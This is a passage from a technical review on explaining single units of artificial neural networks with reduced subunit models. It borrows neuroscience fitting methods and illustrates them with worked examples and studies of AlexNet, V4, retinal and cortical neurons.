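Researchers have to find directions before they can model them. In *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) point out that a sparse autoencoder's basis may not be the only one that reconstructs the layer's activity well. They also cite evidence that common interpretability scores can be high even for random structure. A unit, by contrast, is part of the network whatever method the researcher uses. It therefore seems reasonable to start with the unit and move to directions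 if its reduced model splits into unrelated branches.

### Before or after rectification

Fitting a unit's pre-activation is usually better than fitting its output, because rectification sets all negative values to zero and so removes the differences in how strongly inputs suppress the unit. Rectifying the model's prediction of the pre-activation also gives a prediction of the output.

Rectified outputs can also leave little to fit. When Pospisil and his co-authors showed AlexNet 362 simple shapes, 13% of the units gave zero for every shape and another 7% responded to only one. Such units were especially common in the rectified stages. They excluded units whose responses were sparser or less sparse than those of real neurons, partly because fits to these units were degenerate.

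A model can score well on a unit's pre-activation and still predict its output badly. Suppose the pre-activations for four images are −8, −4, 1 and 2, and a model predicts −8, −4, 0 and 0. Its explained variance is 0.92. After rectification, the true outputs are 0, 0, 1 and 2, and the model predicts zero every time, which is worse than always guessing the average. The errors are the same size in both cases, but the large negative values increase the variance of the pre-activations, so the errors are a smaller fraction of it. It is therefore sensible to fit the pre-activation and report scores for both it and the rectified output.

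### What the reduced model takes as input

A reduced model that takes pixels as input is self-contained and has the same form as the models of V1 cells, but it can be large. A unit in AlexNet's fifth convolutional layer can receive signals from a patch of 163 × 163 pixels, which is 79,707 numbers with three colour values per pixel. One unrestricted linear filter over that patch has a weight for each number, and a subunit model needs several filters.

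Using an earlier layer's units as inputs shortens the list of inputs. A unit in the second convolutional layer receives input from a 5 by 5 grid of positions in 48 channels, or 1,200 numbers. But if the model's inputs are everything the unit receives directly, the unit's pre-activation is exactly a weighted sum of them, so an LN model fits perfectly and explains only the last step. Starting two rectified layers back gives an exact LN-LN model, probably with far too many subunits. Inputs from a nearer layer make the job easier because the reduced model has less of the computation to explain, but each input then needs its own explanation.

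Learned sparse features may be easier to name than units, but they rarely reproduce a layer's activity completely. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses a common workaround. It inserts sparse autoencoders into Gemma-2-2B, calculates the part of each layer's activity that the features miss, and adds that part back as a fixed term so that the model's outputs stay the same. A reduced model that takes these features as inputs has to include the same fixed term or lose some of the input that drives the unit. Any doubt about whether the features are the right ones also applies to the reduced model.

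The inputs can also be properties that a person has measured, such as the curvature of an outline, instead of the network's own quantities. Such a model can be very small and easy to read, but it can't be run on an image until someone has measured those properties.

### Noise, natural data or designed stimuli

White noise sets every input value independently at random. The inputs are therefore uncorrelated, which simplifies the mathematics of fitting, and no theory of the unit biases the choice of stimuli. White noise works well when a unit has few inputs. In *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020) simulated one branch of a brain cell with nine synapses (the contacts through which a cell receives signals). They activated the synapses at random and fitted a network with four hidden units to the resulting voltage. They then tested the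 network on sequences in which each synapse was activated once, at regular intervals, which would almost never have occurred in the random training data. The network predicted the peak voltage with a correlation of 0.99, compared with 0.86 for an index that other researchers had designed for these sequences.

Deep visual units are a much harder case because random pixels look like television static, and no realistic number of samples will contain a dog's snout. Coarse patterns are also faint in noise because independent pixels average out over a large area. A model fitted to a unit's weak responses to such noise may miss most of what the unit does.

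Natural data avoids this problem and covers the inputs on which the network normally runs. But correlated inputs can distort the fit, and the fit can't separate features that always occur together. In an example from Joshi and colleagues, testing whether sentiment varies independently of topic requires text where one changes and the other does not.

Parametrized stimuli, which differ in a few properties that the experimenter controls, can supply those cases. But the unit may depend on properties that the experimenter didn't choose to vary.

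### Showing AlexNet the shapes from a V4 experiment

Pospisil and his co-authors tested AlexNet with 51 simple closed shapes that an earlier study had used on neurons in monkey V4. They showed each shape at up to eight rotations, for 362 images in all. The shapes were white on black and at most 32 pixels wide, whereas AlexNet had been trained only on photographs. For comparison, they had the responses of 109 V4 neurons to the same shapes.

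The model they fitted takes the outline of a shape as a list of elements, such as points, bumps and dents. Each element has a curvature c, from −1 for a sharp dent to 1 for a sharp point, and an angle a that gives its position around the centre of the shape. The predicted response is

r = k × max over elements of [exp(−(c − c₀)² / 2σ₁²) × exp(−(a − a₀)² / 2σ₂²)]

Here c₀ and a₀ are the preferred curvature and angle, σ₁ and σ₂ set the tolerance for each, and k scales the result. The formula uses two of the canonical operations. The multiplication requires an element to have both the right curvature and position, and the maximum lets the best-matching element determine the response. One unit in the second convolutional layer preferred a sharp point at the upper left (a₀ = 135°, σ₂ = 23°). An equally sharp point 46° away would give exp(−2), or about 14%, of the maximum response.

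The predictions for this unit had a correlation of 0.78 with its actual responses, and a unit in the seventh layer reached 0.77. The median V4 neuron reached 0.48, and the medians for AlexNet's layers from the second onwards were somewhat higher. Shuffling each unit's responses among the shapes put 99% of the correlations below 0.07, so the model does not fit arbitrary responses well. In a network with random weights, only about 14% of units exceeded 0.5, so training produced much of the curvature tuning. Still, a correlation of 0.78 means that the model leaves about 39% of the variance unexplained, even for one of the best units.

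Position was a more serious limitation. When the researchers moved the shapes 13 pixels to the left, the second-layer unit still responded at 87% of its maximum strength, but its preferences among the shapes were almost unrelated to those at the centre. The curvature model therefore described the unit at only one position. Units in the deepest layers mostly kept their preferences when the shapes moved.

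The researchers then searched 50,000 photographs for the ones that produced the strongest responses. The second-layer unit responded most to lines at one angle, including lines in textures. It had apparently preferred shapes with a point at the upper left because those shapes have long edges at that angle. Within the shape set, a preference for such points and a preference for such lines predict similar responses. For several units in the third to fifth layers, the photographs matched the curvature models better. One responded to the upward-facing points of wolf ears and steeples, which is close to what its model describes.

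The shapes also had no colour, texture or background, and none were dark figures on a light ground. These omissions mattered more in deeper layers. For the ten units per layer that most resembled V4 neurons, the best photograph produced about twice the response of the best shape in the second to fourth layers, four to five times in the sixth and seventh, and more than eight times in the last. The deepest units probably respond to combinations of shape and properties that the stimulus set kept constant. Pospisil and colleagues argue that artificial stimuli can still reveal an important part of a unit's selectivity. The last layer's unit for the category "red wolf" supports this, since it preferred shapes that resemble a pair of upright ears.

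The five-parameter curvature model predicted the responses of V4 neurons about as well as units from AlexNet, a much larger model. For each neuron, the researchers compared the curvature model with the best-matching unit in all of AlexNet. The curvature model did better for 56 of the 109 neurons and the AlexNet unit for 53, and most of the differences were too small to be significant. AlexNet units have the advantage of also predicting responses to photographs.

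### One condition or the whole repertoire

The same kind of cell can look simple or complicated depending on the range of inputs. Two groups showed this with detailed simulations of large pyramidal cells in layer 5 of the rat's somatosensory cortex, including the branching dendrites that collect the cell's input and the ion channels along them.

Bast, Fruengel and colleagues (2024), in *Network-neuron interactions underlying sensory responses of layer 5 pyramidal tract neurons*, considered a single condition, in which an experimenter moves one whisker of an anaesthetised rat. They searched the simulated input for whatever best predicted a spike, the cell's all-or-nothing output. Three features were enough: when excitatory and inhibitory synapses had been active, how far they were from the cell body, and how long ago the cell last fired. The reduced model is

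P(spike) = g(sum over active synapses of d × t − penalty)

where d is a weight for the synapse's distance from the cell body, t is a weight for the time since it was active (negative for inhibitory synapses), and the penalty is large just after a spike. This is an LN model with a memory of its own output. Synapses more than about 500 micrometres away counted for almost nothing, and excitatory input counted most about 4 milliseconds before the spike.

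The model was 96.7% accurate at predicting whether the cell would fire within 25 milliseconds of the whisker movement. This was the highest accuracy among seven simulated cells; the average was 90.9% and the lowest was 85.0%. The filters had similar shapes in all seven, although the cells differed in branching and ion channels.

The dendrites behaved nonlinearly during these trials. In one cell, calcium spikes, which are strongly nonlinear events in the dendrites, occurred in 18% of trials. The reduced model's accuracy was 86% in trials with calcium spikes and 90% in trials without them, which was not a significant difference. Under this condition, the nonlinear events made little difference to whether the cell fired. Bast and colleagues expect this to be unusual. Their model can't reproduce bursts of spikes, which are more common in awake animals, and they think each new condition will probably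 need its own reduction.

Beniaguev and colleagues wanted one model to cover the cell's full range of behavior. They activated synapses all over the dendrites at random, with widely varying rates, and trained networks to predict both the voltage and the spikes at each millisecond. A good fit required seven layers with 128 channels each, and this network explained 94.6% of the variance in voltage. For spikes, its AUC was 0.991, meaning that it gave a random moment with a spike a higher score than a random moment without one 99.1% of the time. According to the version published in 2021, five to eight layers were necessary, and the network also worked well on inputs far outside its training range.

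Bast and colleagues reported a nearly identical AUC of 0.990 for the cell on which they developed their method. The two scores are weak evidence of which reduction is better, since one covers a single whisker movement and the other a very wide range of input.

Part of the complexity came from the NMDA receptors, whose current depends on the voltage nearby. When Beniaguev and colleagues removed them, a single hidden layer was enough. The choice of model also added complexity. The researchers called their network's size an upper bound, and Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues (2023), in *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron*, later confirmed that it was far too high. A standard recurrent network, which carries information forward from one moment to the next, matched the original network's spike predictions with 266,000 parameters instead of about 10 million. A recurrent model designed to resemble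 a neuron needed only about 8,000. However, its individual parameters don't have a biological meaning, so it is harder to interpret than a weighted count.

A simple model can sometimes cover a wide range of conditions. In *Global and Multiplexed Dendritic Computations under In Vivo-like Conditions*, Ujfalussy, Makara and colleagues (2018) simulated a cell from layers 2 and 3 receiving complex input like that in a living brain. A linear sum followed by a single nonlinearity predicted the cell's voltage with over 90% accuracy. A similar model reached 95% for a granule cell, a small cell in the cerebellum.

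A very narrow condition guarantees that a simple model will fit a unit in an artificial network. Suppose the network uses only weighted sums, rectification and max pooling, and the images in a set are so similar that no earlier unit switches on or off and every pool selects the same input. The unit's pre-activation is then exactly a linear function of the pixels over that set, whatever it does elsewhere, so a perfect linear fit there is no evidence that the unit is simple. If the condition is very wide, the reduced model may have to grow until it is hardly easier to understand than the network. The researcher should choose the range of images to suit the question. For example, photographs of wolves and dogs may be enough to find out how a unit separates the two, as long as the researcher states that limit and tests separately how the model does outside it.

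### What changes when the neuron is artificial

Many habits of neuroscience exist because recordings are noisy, short and incomplete. The V4 comparison shows how much easier an artificial unit is to study:

| | V4 neuron | AlexNet unit |
|---|---|---|
| Same image shown again | Spike count varies, so experimenters average 3–5 repeats | Identical response |
| Number of stimuli | A few hundred, limited by recording time | As many as computing time allows |
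| Suppression below threshold | Mostly invisible in spike counts | Visible in the pre-activation |
| Connections | Largely unknown | Every weight is available |

Noise can change the result of comparing neurons with artificial units. Before correction for noise, the curvature model fitted V4 neurons less well than it fitted units in most of AlexNet's layers. After Pospisil and colleagues estimated and removed the effect of noise, the median fit was better for V4 than for any layer. An artificial unit needs no such correction, so all the variance that a reduced model misses is due to error in the model.

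A researcher can query a network unit without limit, and so can choose stimuli to answer a specific question. If a curvature model and a line model both fit the unit's responses to the shapes, the researcher can generate images for which the two models predict different responses and run them within minutes. An experimenter working with a real neuron would have to keep recording from the same cell while doing this. Because the network's weights are known, the researcher can also build the reduced model from the network's own connections, which a recording never allows.

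These advantages don't produce a small model by themselves. The two groups that studied layer 5 cells had most of them because they worked with simulations. Bast and colleagues used simulations because all of a cell's inputs are so difficult to measure in a living animal. Both groups had every equation of their simulated cells but still had to choose a condition and search for a simpler description.

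## Finding a unit's input directions and fitting its subunits

After choosing the unit, its inputs and the range of conditions, a researcher can fit the reduced model using only inputs, the unit's responses to them and, where available, gradients. Fitting all the subunits at once is hard because they have so many weights. Many methods therefore first find the few input directions that the unit depends on, and then look for the subunits.

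A direction here means a filter w, and w · x is the input's position along it. A unit depends on two directions if you can calculate its response from w₁ · x and w₂ · x alone. Changing the input without changing either number then leaves the response unchanged.

### Averages, covariances and gradients

The simplest tool is the response-weighted average. The researcher shows the unit many random inputs, multiplies each input by the response f(x), and averages the results:

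average = mean of f(x) x

A pixel gets a positive weight if it tends to be bright when the unit responds strongly. For a neuron, f(x) is the number of spikes, and dividing the weights by the mean spike count gives the spike-triggered average, the average stimulus that came before a spike.

The response-weighted covariance uses products of pairs of input values:

covariance term = mean of f(x) (xxᵀ − I)

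Here xxᵀ is the table of pairwise products of the input values, and its average is the identity matrix I when the inputs are independent with variance 1. In the resulting matrix, the entry for two pixels is positive if the unit responds more when their values have the same sign. The eigenvectors of this matrix are directions along which the exciting inputs are more or less spread out than inputs in general, and the eigenvalues measure the difference in spread. If a neuron depends on only a few features, only a few eigenvalues stand out, as *What causes a neuron to spike?* explains for the spike-triggered version.

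A network unit also has a gradient, ∇f(x), which lists how steeply the response rises with each input value near x. The average outer product of gradients is

gradient matrix = mean of ∇f(x) ∇f(x)ᵀ

This matrix gives the mean squared slope of the response along any direction. Standard software computes the gradient exactly for a network unit, whereas experimenters cannot measure it directly for a recorded neuron.

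### A worked example

Let the inputs be independent standard normal numbers, and let w₁ and w₂ have length 1 and be at right angles. The unit has one squared subunit and one rectified subunit:

f(x) = (w₁ · x)² + max(0, w₂ · x)

The values a = w₁ · x and b = w₂ · x are also independent standard normal numbers, so the means of a, a², a³ and a⁴ are 0, 1, 0 and 3. The mean of rect(b) is 1/√(2π), or about 0.40. The mean of b × rect(b) is 0.5, half the mean of b², and the mean of b² × rect(b) is 2/√(2π), or about 0.80.

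The component of the response-weighted average along w₁ is the mean of a × f. This equals the mean of a³ plus the mean of a times the mean of rect(b), and both terms are 0. The component along w₂ is the mean of b × f, which is 0 + 0.5. The input's component along any direction at right angles to both is independent of the response, so it averages to 0. The response-weighted average is therefore 0.5 w₂, which has no component along w₁.

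The part of the covariance term along w₁ is the mean of (a² − 1) × f. The squared subunit contributes 3 − 1 = 2, and the rectified one contributes nothing because a² − 1 has mean 0 and is independent of b. Along w₂, the squared subunit contributes nothing and the rectified one contributes 0.80 − 0.40 = 0.40. The cross term, the mean of a × b × f, is 0 because both of its terms contain an odd power of a. The covariance term is therefore 2 w₁w₁ᵀ + 0.40 w₂w₂ᵀ.

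The gradient is 2a w₁ + h w₂, where h is 1 if b is positive and 0 otherwise. Multiplying it by itself gives

4a² w₁w₁ᵀ + h w₂w₂ᵀ + 2ah (w₁w₂ᵀ + w₂w₁ᵀ)

The mean of a² is 1, the mean of h is one half, and the last term averages to 0. The gradient matrix is therefore 4 w₁w₁ᵀ + 0.5 w₂w₂ᵀ.

| Method | Along w₁ (squared) | Along w₂ (rectified) |
|---|---|---|
| Response-weighted average | 0 | 0.5 |
| Response-weighted covariance | 2 | 0.40 |
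| Gradient matrix | 4 | 0.5 |

Integration by parts explains this pattern. For standard normal inputs, it shows that the response-weighted average equals the average gradient and the covariance term equals the average curvature (the matrix of second derivatives). The slope of a squared subunit is negative as often as it is positive, so it cancels in the average. A rectified subunit is linear except at its kink, so its average curvature of 0.40 comes entirely from the kink.

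Positive and negative curvature can also cancel. If f = s³ − 3s for a single direction s, the average slope and the average curvature are both 0, so neither of the first two methods finds s. The gradient matrix averages squared slopes, which can't cancel, and its value here is 18. It is zero only along directions that don't affect the response.

### Sampling noise, correlated inputs and ripples

Using gradients also takes far fewer inputs. Suppose x in the worked example has 1,000 values and the researcher runs 10,000 random inputs. Each entry of the response-weighted average then has a standard error of about 0.02. Together, the errors in the 1,000 entries form a vector of length 0.66, which is longer than the true answer of 0.5 w₂. Subtracting the mean response first reduces this error only to 0.48. The covariance term also has about half a million separate entries to estimate. But every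 gradient lies exactly in the plane of w₁ and w₂, so two inputs whose gradients point in different directions are enough to find that plane. A real unit probably depends a little on many other directions, so it will need more than two.

Averages and covariances also require certain kinds of input. *White Noise Analysis of Neural Networks* (2019), which applies these neuroscience methods to artificial networks such as a classifier of handwritten digits, points out that the average is an unbiased estimate only if the inputs are spherically symmetric, as Gaussian white noise is. For example, if a unit responds only to pixel 1, but pixels 1 and 2 have a correlation of 0.8, the response-weighted average is (1, 0.8), so pixel 2 wrongly appears to affect the unit. Multiplying by the inverse of the input covariance corrects this and gives (1, 0). The correction is incomplete for photographs, because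 their pixels depend on one another in ways that correlations don't capture.

The gradient in this example is (1, 0) for any set of inputs. The choice of inputs only determines which gradients are averaged, so a researcher can use photographs. This is a big advantage for deep units, which white noise barely activates.

A rectified output has a gradient of zero whenever the unit is off, so it is better to differentiate the pre-activation. Gradients also exaggerate fine ripples. Adding 0.01 sin(100 w₃ · x) to the worked example, with w₃ at right angles to the other two directions, changes the response by at most 0.01. But the slope of the added term swings between −1 and 1, so the gradient matrix gains a term of 0.5 w₃w₃ᵀ, as large as the term for the rectified subunit. Averaging each gradient over small random changes to the input removes most of these ripples.

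### Reducing a network model of auditory cortex

Wingert, Parida and colleagues (2024), in *Convolutional neural network models describe the encoding subspace of local circuits*, applied the gradient approach to networks that predict neurons in the auditory cortex. They recorded from awake ferrets at 67 sites while playing rapid sequences of natural sound clips, and trained a four-layer convolutional network to predict the neurons at each site. They then reduced the network's model of each neuron in four steps:

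1. At every moment, compute the gradient of the predicted firing rate with respect to the last 250 milliseconds of sound. With 32 frequency bands and 25 time steps, each gradient is a filter of 800 numbers.
2. Apply principal component analysis to these filters, and keep enough components to account for 90% of their variance. This took seven on average, and three components already accounted for 81%.
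3. Project the sound onto the components, which leaves about seven numbers at each moment.
4. Train a small two-layer network to predict the neuron's firing from those numbers alone.

On new sounds, the median noise-corrected correlation with the recorded responses was 0.650 for the full network, 0.633 for the reduced model and 0.435 for an LN model. The reduced model therefore kept about 92% of the full network's advantage over the LN model. Its predictions also correlated strongly with the full network's, which matters more than the fit to the recordings if the aim is to explain the network.

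The researchers also tried simpler rules for combining the seven numbers. A weighted sum did about as well as the LN model. Adding squares and pairwise products gave a score between those of the LN model and the full network. A model built only from the average and covariance terms would probably also fall short of the full network, because it too stops at second order.

The gradient matrix keeps the average gradient, which principal component analysis normally subtracts first. In the worked example, subtracting it would halve the w₂ term to 0.25. A purely linear unit has the same gradient everywhere, so the subtraction would leave nothing. Anyone copying the procedure can avoid this by skipping the subtraction or adding the average gradient back as an extra direction.

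A simple unit can depend on many input directions. *Maximally informative "stimulus energies" in the analysis of neural responses* (2012) gives the example of a simulated auditory neuron that filters a sound and then smooths its energy over time. Covariance analysis gave two leading eigenvalues when the smoothing was brief but many when it was long, although the neuron was still detecting one feature, at different times. Similarly, an image unit that pools one edge filter over 16 positions can depend on 16 directions. Such units have a short description only if the model treats their filters as copies of one filter.

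### Describing a fitted network by Taylor expansion

Costabile, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2023), in *Model discovery to link neural activity to behavioral tasks*, also fit a convolutional network to each neuron and analyse the network afterwards. Their method, MINE (model identification of neural encoding), relies on the Taylor expansion, which approximates a function near a point x₀:

f(x₀ + d) ≈ f(x₀) + ∇f(x₀) · d + ½ dᵀHd

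H is the matrix of second derivatives. The gradient term gives the neuron's receptive field. An off-diagonal entry of H is nonzero only if the effect of one input depends on another, so the second-order term shows which inputs interact. MINE also uses the expansion to measure how nonlinear the neuron's response is.

To test MINE, the researchers simulated neurons that depended on two continuous inputs, like sensory signals, and two on-or-off inputs, like movements. The fitted networks predicted responses on unseen data very well. Plain linear regression failed for most types of response. A regression with all pairwise products did better, but the researchers designed it using their knowledge of how they had generated the data.

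MINE's networks use a smooth activation function so that second derivatives exist everywhere, but a researcher explaining an existing network can't choose its activation function. In the worked example, a Taylor expansion at nearly any input gives a curvature of 2 along w₁ and 0 along w₂, because it uses only derivatives at that input and so misses the kink. The response-weighted covariance reflects the kink because it averages over inputs on both sides of it. Second derivatives at single points are therefore a poor guide to how features interact in networks with rectified units.

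### Why directions are not yet subunits

In the worked example the subunits were at right angles, and the eigenvectors matched them. Real subunits often overlap. Suppose a unit adds two rectified subunits whose filters u₁ and u₂ have length 1 and are 60° apart. Each is on for half of all inputs, and both are on for a third of them, so the gradient matrix is

½ u₁u₁ᵀ + ½ u₂u₂ᵀ + ⅓ (u₁u₂ᵀ + u₂u₁ᵀ)

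Its eigenvectors point along u₁ + u₂, with eigenvalue 1.25, and u₁ − u₂, with eigenvalue 0.08. They span the same plane as u₁ and u₂, but neither is a subunit. The sum is the whole receptive field, and the difference contrasts its two parts. *Inference of neuronal functional circuitry with spike-triggered non-negative matrix factorization* (Liu, Schreyer and colleagues, 2017) reports the same problem in salamander retinal ganglion cells, where covariance analysis produced wave-like patterns across the receptive field instead of compact subunits.

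To identify the subunits from the plane, the researcher has to make an assumption about what subunits are like, and the fitting methods differ mainly in this assumption. Most of the methods were developed for neurons, but they use spikes only to select or weight inputs, so a unit's rectified output can replace the spike count.

### Fitting shifted copies of a filter

To fit the convolutional subunit model, with its one shared filter k per channel, Vintch and colleagues wrote the subunit nonlinearity as a sum of tent-shaped curves T₁, T₂ and so on, each multiplied by an adjustable height a. If the tents peak at whole numbers, for instance, a drive of 0.4 gives 0.6 times the height at 0 plus 0.4 times the height at 1. Before the output nonlinearity, one channel is then

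sum over positions p of wₚ × [a₁T₁(k · xₚ) + a₂T₂(k · xₚ) + …]

The procedure starts from a guess for the filter k and computes the drive at every position. With k fixed, the formula is linear in the heights when the pooling weights w are fixed, and linear in w when the heights are fixed, so ordinary least squares can find the best values of each in turn. The filter is inside the nonlinearity, so the procedure adjusts it gradually to reduce the error. It repeats these updates until the error stops falling.

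An 8 by 8 filter fits in 81 positions on a patch of 16 by 16 pixels. One channel with 13 heights needs 64 + 81 + 13 = 158 numbers, whereas 81 unrelated filters of that size would need 5,184. If a network unit takes input from one convolutional channel at several positions, those inputs share one filter. Deeper units take input from many channels, so they are likely to need several shared filters.

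### Factorizing the exciting inputs

Liu and colleagues assume that subunit filters have no negative weights. Their method stacks the stimuli that preceded spikes into a matrix S, with one row per spike and one column per pixel, and approximates it by a product W × M. Each row of M is a candidate subunit, which they call a module, and W holds the amount of each module in each stimulus. The values in M can't be negative, but those in W can. The fit minimizes

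‖S − WM‖² + λ × sum over pixels of (total module weight at that pixel)²

The second term discourages modules that overlap needlessly.

The factorization finds subunits by grouping pixels that are correlated in the response-weighted covariance. For example, take a unit that computes max(0, x₁ + x₂) + max(0, x₃ + x₄) from white noise. Opposite values of pixels 1 and 2 cancel within their shared subunit, whereas pixels 1 and 3 feed different subunits and can't cancel each other. As a result, the response-weighted covariance is 0.28 between pixels 1 and 2 and zero between pixels 1 and 3. The input must be white noise, because the factorization would also group pixels that were already correlated in the input. The method fails for a purely linear unit.

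The algorithm starts with random modules and alternates between finding the best W for the current M and the best M for the current W. To avoid poor solutions, it periodically deletes, duplicates or splits modules, or adds noise to them, and keeps the change only if the fit improves. Liu and colleagues ran it with 20 modules for every cell, which was more than they expected to need. Some modules became compact patches that strongly affected firing, and the rest stayed noise. They kept modules that were spatially smooth or had a large effect on the firing rate.

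The method does not allow negative weights, which is a serious limitation for most network units. An edge filter needs both positive and negative weights, so the method could not represent it as one subunit.

### Clustering the exciting inputs

Shah, Brackbill and colleagues (2020), in *Inference of nonlinear receptive field subunits with spike-triggered clustering*, allow filters of any shape but fix the subunit nonlinearity as an exponential. The response is

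r = g(w₁ exp(K₁ · x) + w₂ exp(K₂ · x) + …)

where the K are filters and the weights w are not negative. Inputs that produce spikes should fall into groups according to which subunit they activated. Leaving g aside at first, the algorithm starts from random filters and repeats three updates, in which y is the response to input x:

1. Divide the credit for each input among the subunits. Subunit n gets the share αₙ = wₙ exp(Kₙ · x) / (sum of the same quantity over all subunits).
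2. Replace each filter by the average of the inputs, weighted by y × αₙ.
3. Set wₙ to the mean of y × αₙ, times exp(−½ Kₙ · Kₙ).

With drives of 3 and −1 and equal weights, the first subunit gets 98% of the credit. The exponential makes the updates simple because, for Gaussian inputs, the mean of exp(K · x) equals exp(½ K · K), so the algorithm only has to process inputs that produced a response. A typical fit took about 100 rounds and a few minutes on one processor core. With a single subunit, the filter is the spike-triggered average.

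Shah and colleagues chose the number of subunits by comparing predictions on held-out data. For OFF parasol cells, a type of ganglion cell in the macaque, four to six subunits usually worked best. As they raised the number, one existing subunit typically split in two and the others hardly changed. The same happened with cells in V1.

With finer pixels, one subunit took the shape of the whole receptive field and the others were mostly noise. The researchers fixed this with a penalty on isolated weights, which divides the size of each weight by 0.01 plus the total size of its neighbours. For a weight of 0.5, the penalty is 50 if its neighbours are all zero, but about 0.25 if they add up to 2. The researchers also fitted four neighbouring cells with one shared set of subunits, and 12 shared subunits predicted about as well as 15 separate ones. Units in the same layer of a network read the same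 inputs, so sharing subunits may shorten their descriptions too.

### Gradient descent on a small model

The most flexible approach is to train the subunit model as a small network, adjusting all its parameters together to reduce the prediction error. It can use any differentiable nonlinearity and any set of inputs.

Nguyen and colleagues fitted cells in the cat visual cortex this way, using responses to 7,500 natural images. Apart from an output nonlinearity, their model is

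sum over positions p of wₚ G(k · xₚ)

where G leaves positive drives unchanged and multiplies negative ones by a fitted number α. If α is 1, G does nothing and the model collapses into an LN model. A value of 0 gives rectification, and −1 gives the absolute value, which is equally sensitive to both signs. For drives of 3 and −1 with equal weights, the three settings give 2, 3 and 4. Fitting one number thus places each cell on a continuous scale between simple and complex.

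Shah and colleagues note that this flexible form of training takes far more iterations than clustering and can settle on a poor solution.

### Recovering subunits that are already known

Researchers who simulate a ganglion cell know its true subunits, so they can check whether a method finds them. In *Revealing Fine Structures of the Retinal Receptive Field by Deep Learning Networks*, Yan, Zheng and colleagues (2018) ran this test for gradient descent on a small convolutional network. Liu and colleagues tested their own method this way, as did Shah and colleagues.

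| Method | Simulated cell | Data | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factorization (Liu and colleagues) | 5 subunits of 4 × 4 pixels, one overlapping the other four | 3,500 spikes | Found all five |
| Clustering (Shah and colleagues) | 12 subunits fed by 64 photoreceptors | 24 minutes of coarse noise | Found fewer, larger subunits, each a group of neighbours |
| Gradient descent (Yan and colleagues) | 4 subunits of 2 × 2 pixels | 600,000 images | Found all four with four filters; a fifth filter stayed noise |

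The factorization was robust. Its results stopped improving after about 1,500 spikes and deteriorated sharply only when Liu and colleagues replaced about half the spikes with random ones. When it began to fail, it lost some subunits entirely and kept the others intact. They also recorded from 17 bipolar cells, which supply the input to ganglion cells, and nine had receptive fields that closely matched a subunit. They didn't expect every bipolar cell to match, since not all connect to a nearby ganglion cell.

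The clustering recovered blends of subunits because the noise covered the receptive field with only 6 by 6 pixels, too few to separate 12 subunits. Shah and colleagues report accurate recovery with sufficient data, and their simulations included six hours of stimulation that drove each photoreceptor separately. That much data is easy to collect from a network unit.

A network can predict a cell accurately even if its filters don't match the cell's subunits. When Yan and colleagues used two or more convolutional layers, the network predicted the simulated cell equally well however many filters it had. When it had only one, that filter took the shape of the whole receptive field, so the later layers must have performed the subunits' computations.

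Shah and colleagues also compared clustering with factorization on a simulated cell with five subunits. Factorization often returned mixtures of subunits, and its results varied more between random starts. But they ran factorization without its sparseness penalty and with only one perturbation, against the advice of Liu and colleagues, so the comparison probably understates how well it can work. Shah and colleagues' comparison of clustering with a convolutional model, on recordings from a ganglion cell and a V1 complex cell, is more useful for choosing a method. The convolutional model predicted better with little data, but clustering predicted better with more, because the subunits were not quite exact copies of one another.

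### Better inputs for fitting, and the final refit

White noise is an inefficient way to expose subunits, since an LN model already predicts much of the response to it. Shah and colleagues therefore designed a "null" stimulus. If k is the cell's average filter, scaled to length 1, they replaced each noise image x by

x − (k · x) k

An LN model with this filter gives the same output for every such image, so any variation in the response must come from nonlinear processing. They adjusted the images further to keep pixel values within the monitor's range and preserve each pixel's variance.

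Real OFF parasol cells responded to these null images with a reproducible pattern. A model with one subunit failed to predict this pattern, with average correlations of 0.02, 0.12 and 0.03 in three retinas. Accuracy rose with the number of subunits and levelled off at about four to six. For white noise of the same duration, extra subunits barely improved accuracy. Null images are just as easy to make for a network unit, and they should quickly show whether its model needs more than one subunit.

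When Shah and colleagues estimated subunits directly from natural images, every subunit came out nearly identical to the whole receptive field, probably because neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated. They solved this by estimating the shapes of the filters from white noise, then using natural images only to refit the strength of each subunit and the output nonlinearity. The subunit model in *Modeling spatial contrast sensitivity in responses of primate retinal ganglion cells* also keeps its filters fixed, and its only free parameters are one weight per subunit and two numbers for the output curve.

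For a deep network unit, gradients on natural images can replace white noise as the source of the input directions. Gradient descent on a small subunit model can then find the filters within those directions. The final refit should use the inputs the reduced model is meant to cover. Even after this refit, the retinal model missed some bursts of firing in response to natural images, however many subunits it had. Shah and colleagues suggest that the model may also need gain control, such as normalization, or nonlinear interactions between subunits.

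## Why subunit fits go wrong

A fitted subunit model can predict a unit's responses well and still have the wrong filters, the wrong number of subunits or the wrong rule for combining them. Several of these faults remain in fits to network units, which have neither the noise nor the short recordings that could explain them in real neurons. The last column of this table assumes unlimited noise-free data of the same kind.

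| Fault | Usual sign | With unlimited noise-free data |
|---|---|---|
| Several equivalent solutions | Equally accurate fits have different filters | Persists |
| Local optima | The final error depends on the random start | Persists |
| Features that occur together | A wrong rule scores almost as well as the right one | Disappears if the features sometimes differ and the model family is right |
| Wrong number of subunits | Blended, duplicated or noisy subunits | Noisy subunits disappear, but there may be no correct number |
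| Wrong family of nonlinearity | Each extra subunit helps a little | Persists |
| A unit that rarely responds | Few inputs carry information | Disappears if the unit ever responds |

### Different subunits with the same response

Take the energy model, which squares two drives s₁ and s₂ and adds them. Now define two new drives:

t₁ = 0.6s₁ + 0.8s₂

t₂ = 0.8s₁ − 0.6s₂

Rotating the pair of drives s₁ and s₂ by any angle gives new drives t₁ and t₂ with the same sum of squares for every input, because the cross terms in t₁² + t₂² cancel. For example, drives of 3 and −1 can become 1 and 3, and the response is 10 either way. Each new drive is also the output of a linear filter, so the responses fit both pairs of filters equally well. If the original filters detect vertical and horizontal edges, a rotation by 45° gives detectors of the two diagonals.

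Squared subunits remain ambiguous even when one is suppressive. Suppose the unit computes s₁² − s₂², where s₁ and s₂ are the outputs of the excitatory and suppressive filters. With t₁ = 1.25s₁ + 0.75s₂ and t₂ = 0.75s₁ + 1.25s₂, the difference t₁² − t₂² equals s₁² − s₂², so the fitted "excitatory" filter can contain some of the suppressive feature. Making all subunits shifted copies of one filter removes most of this ambiguity, but not all. If the unit pools squared outputs evenly over a large area, the total depends on the width and angle of the filter's stripes but not on where they sit within the filter, so an edge filter and a bar filter can fit equally well. With squared subunits, it is safest to describe the plane that the filters span and how strongly the unit responds in each direction within it, because the data determine both.

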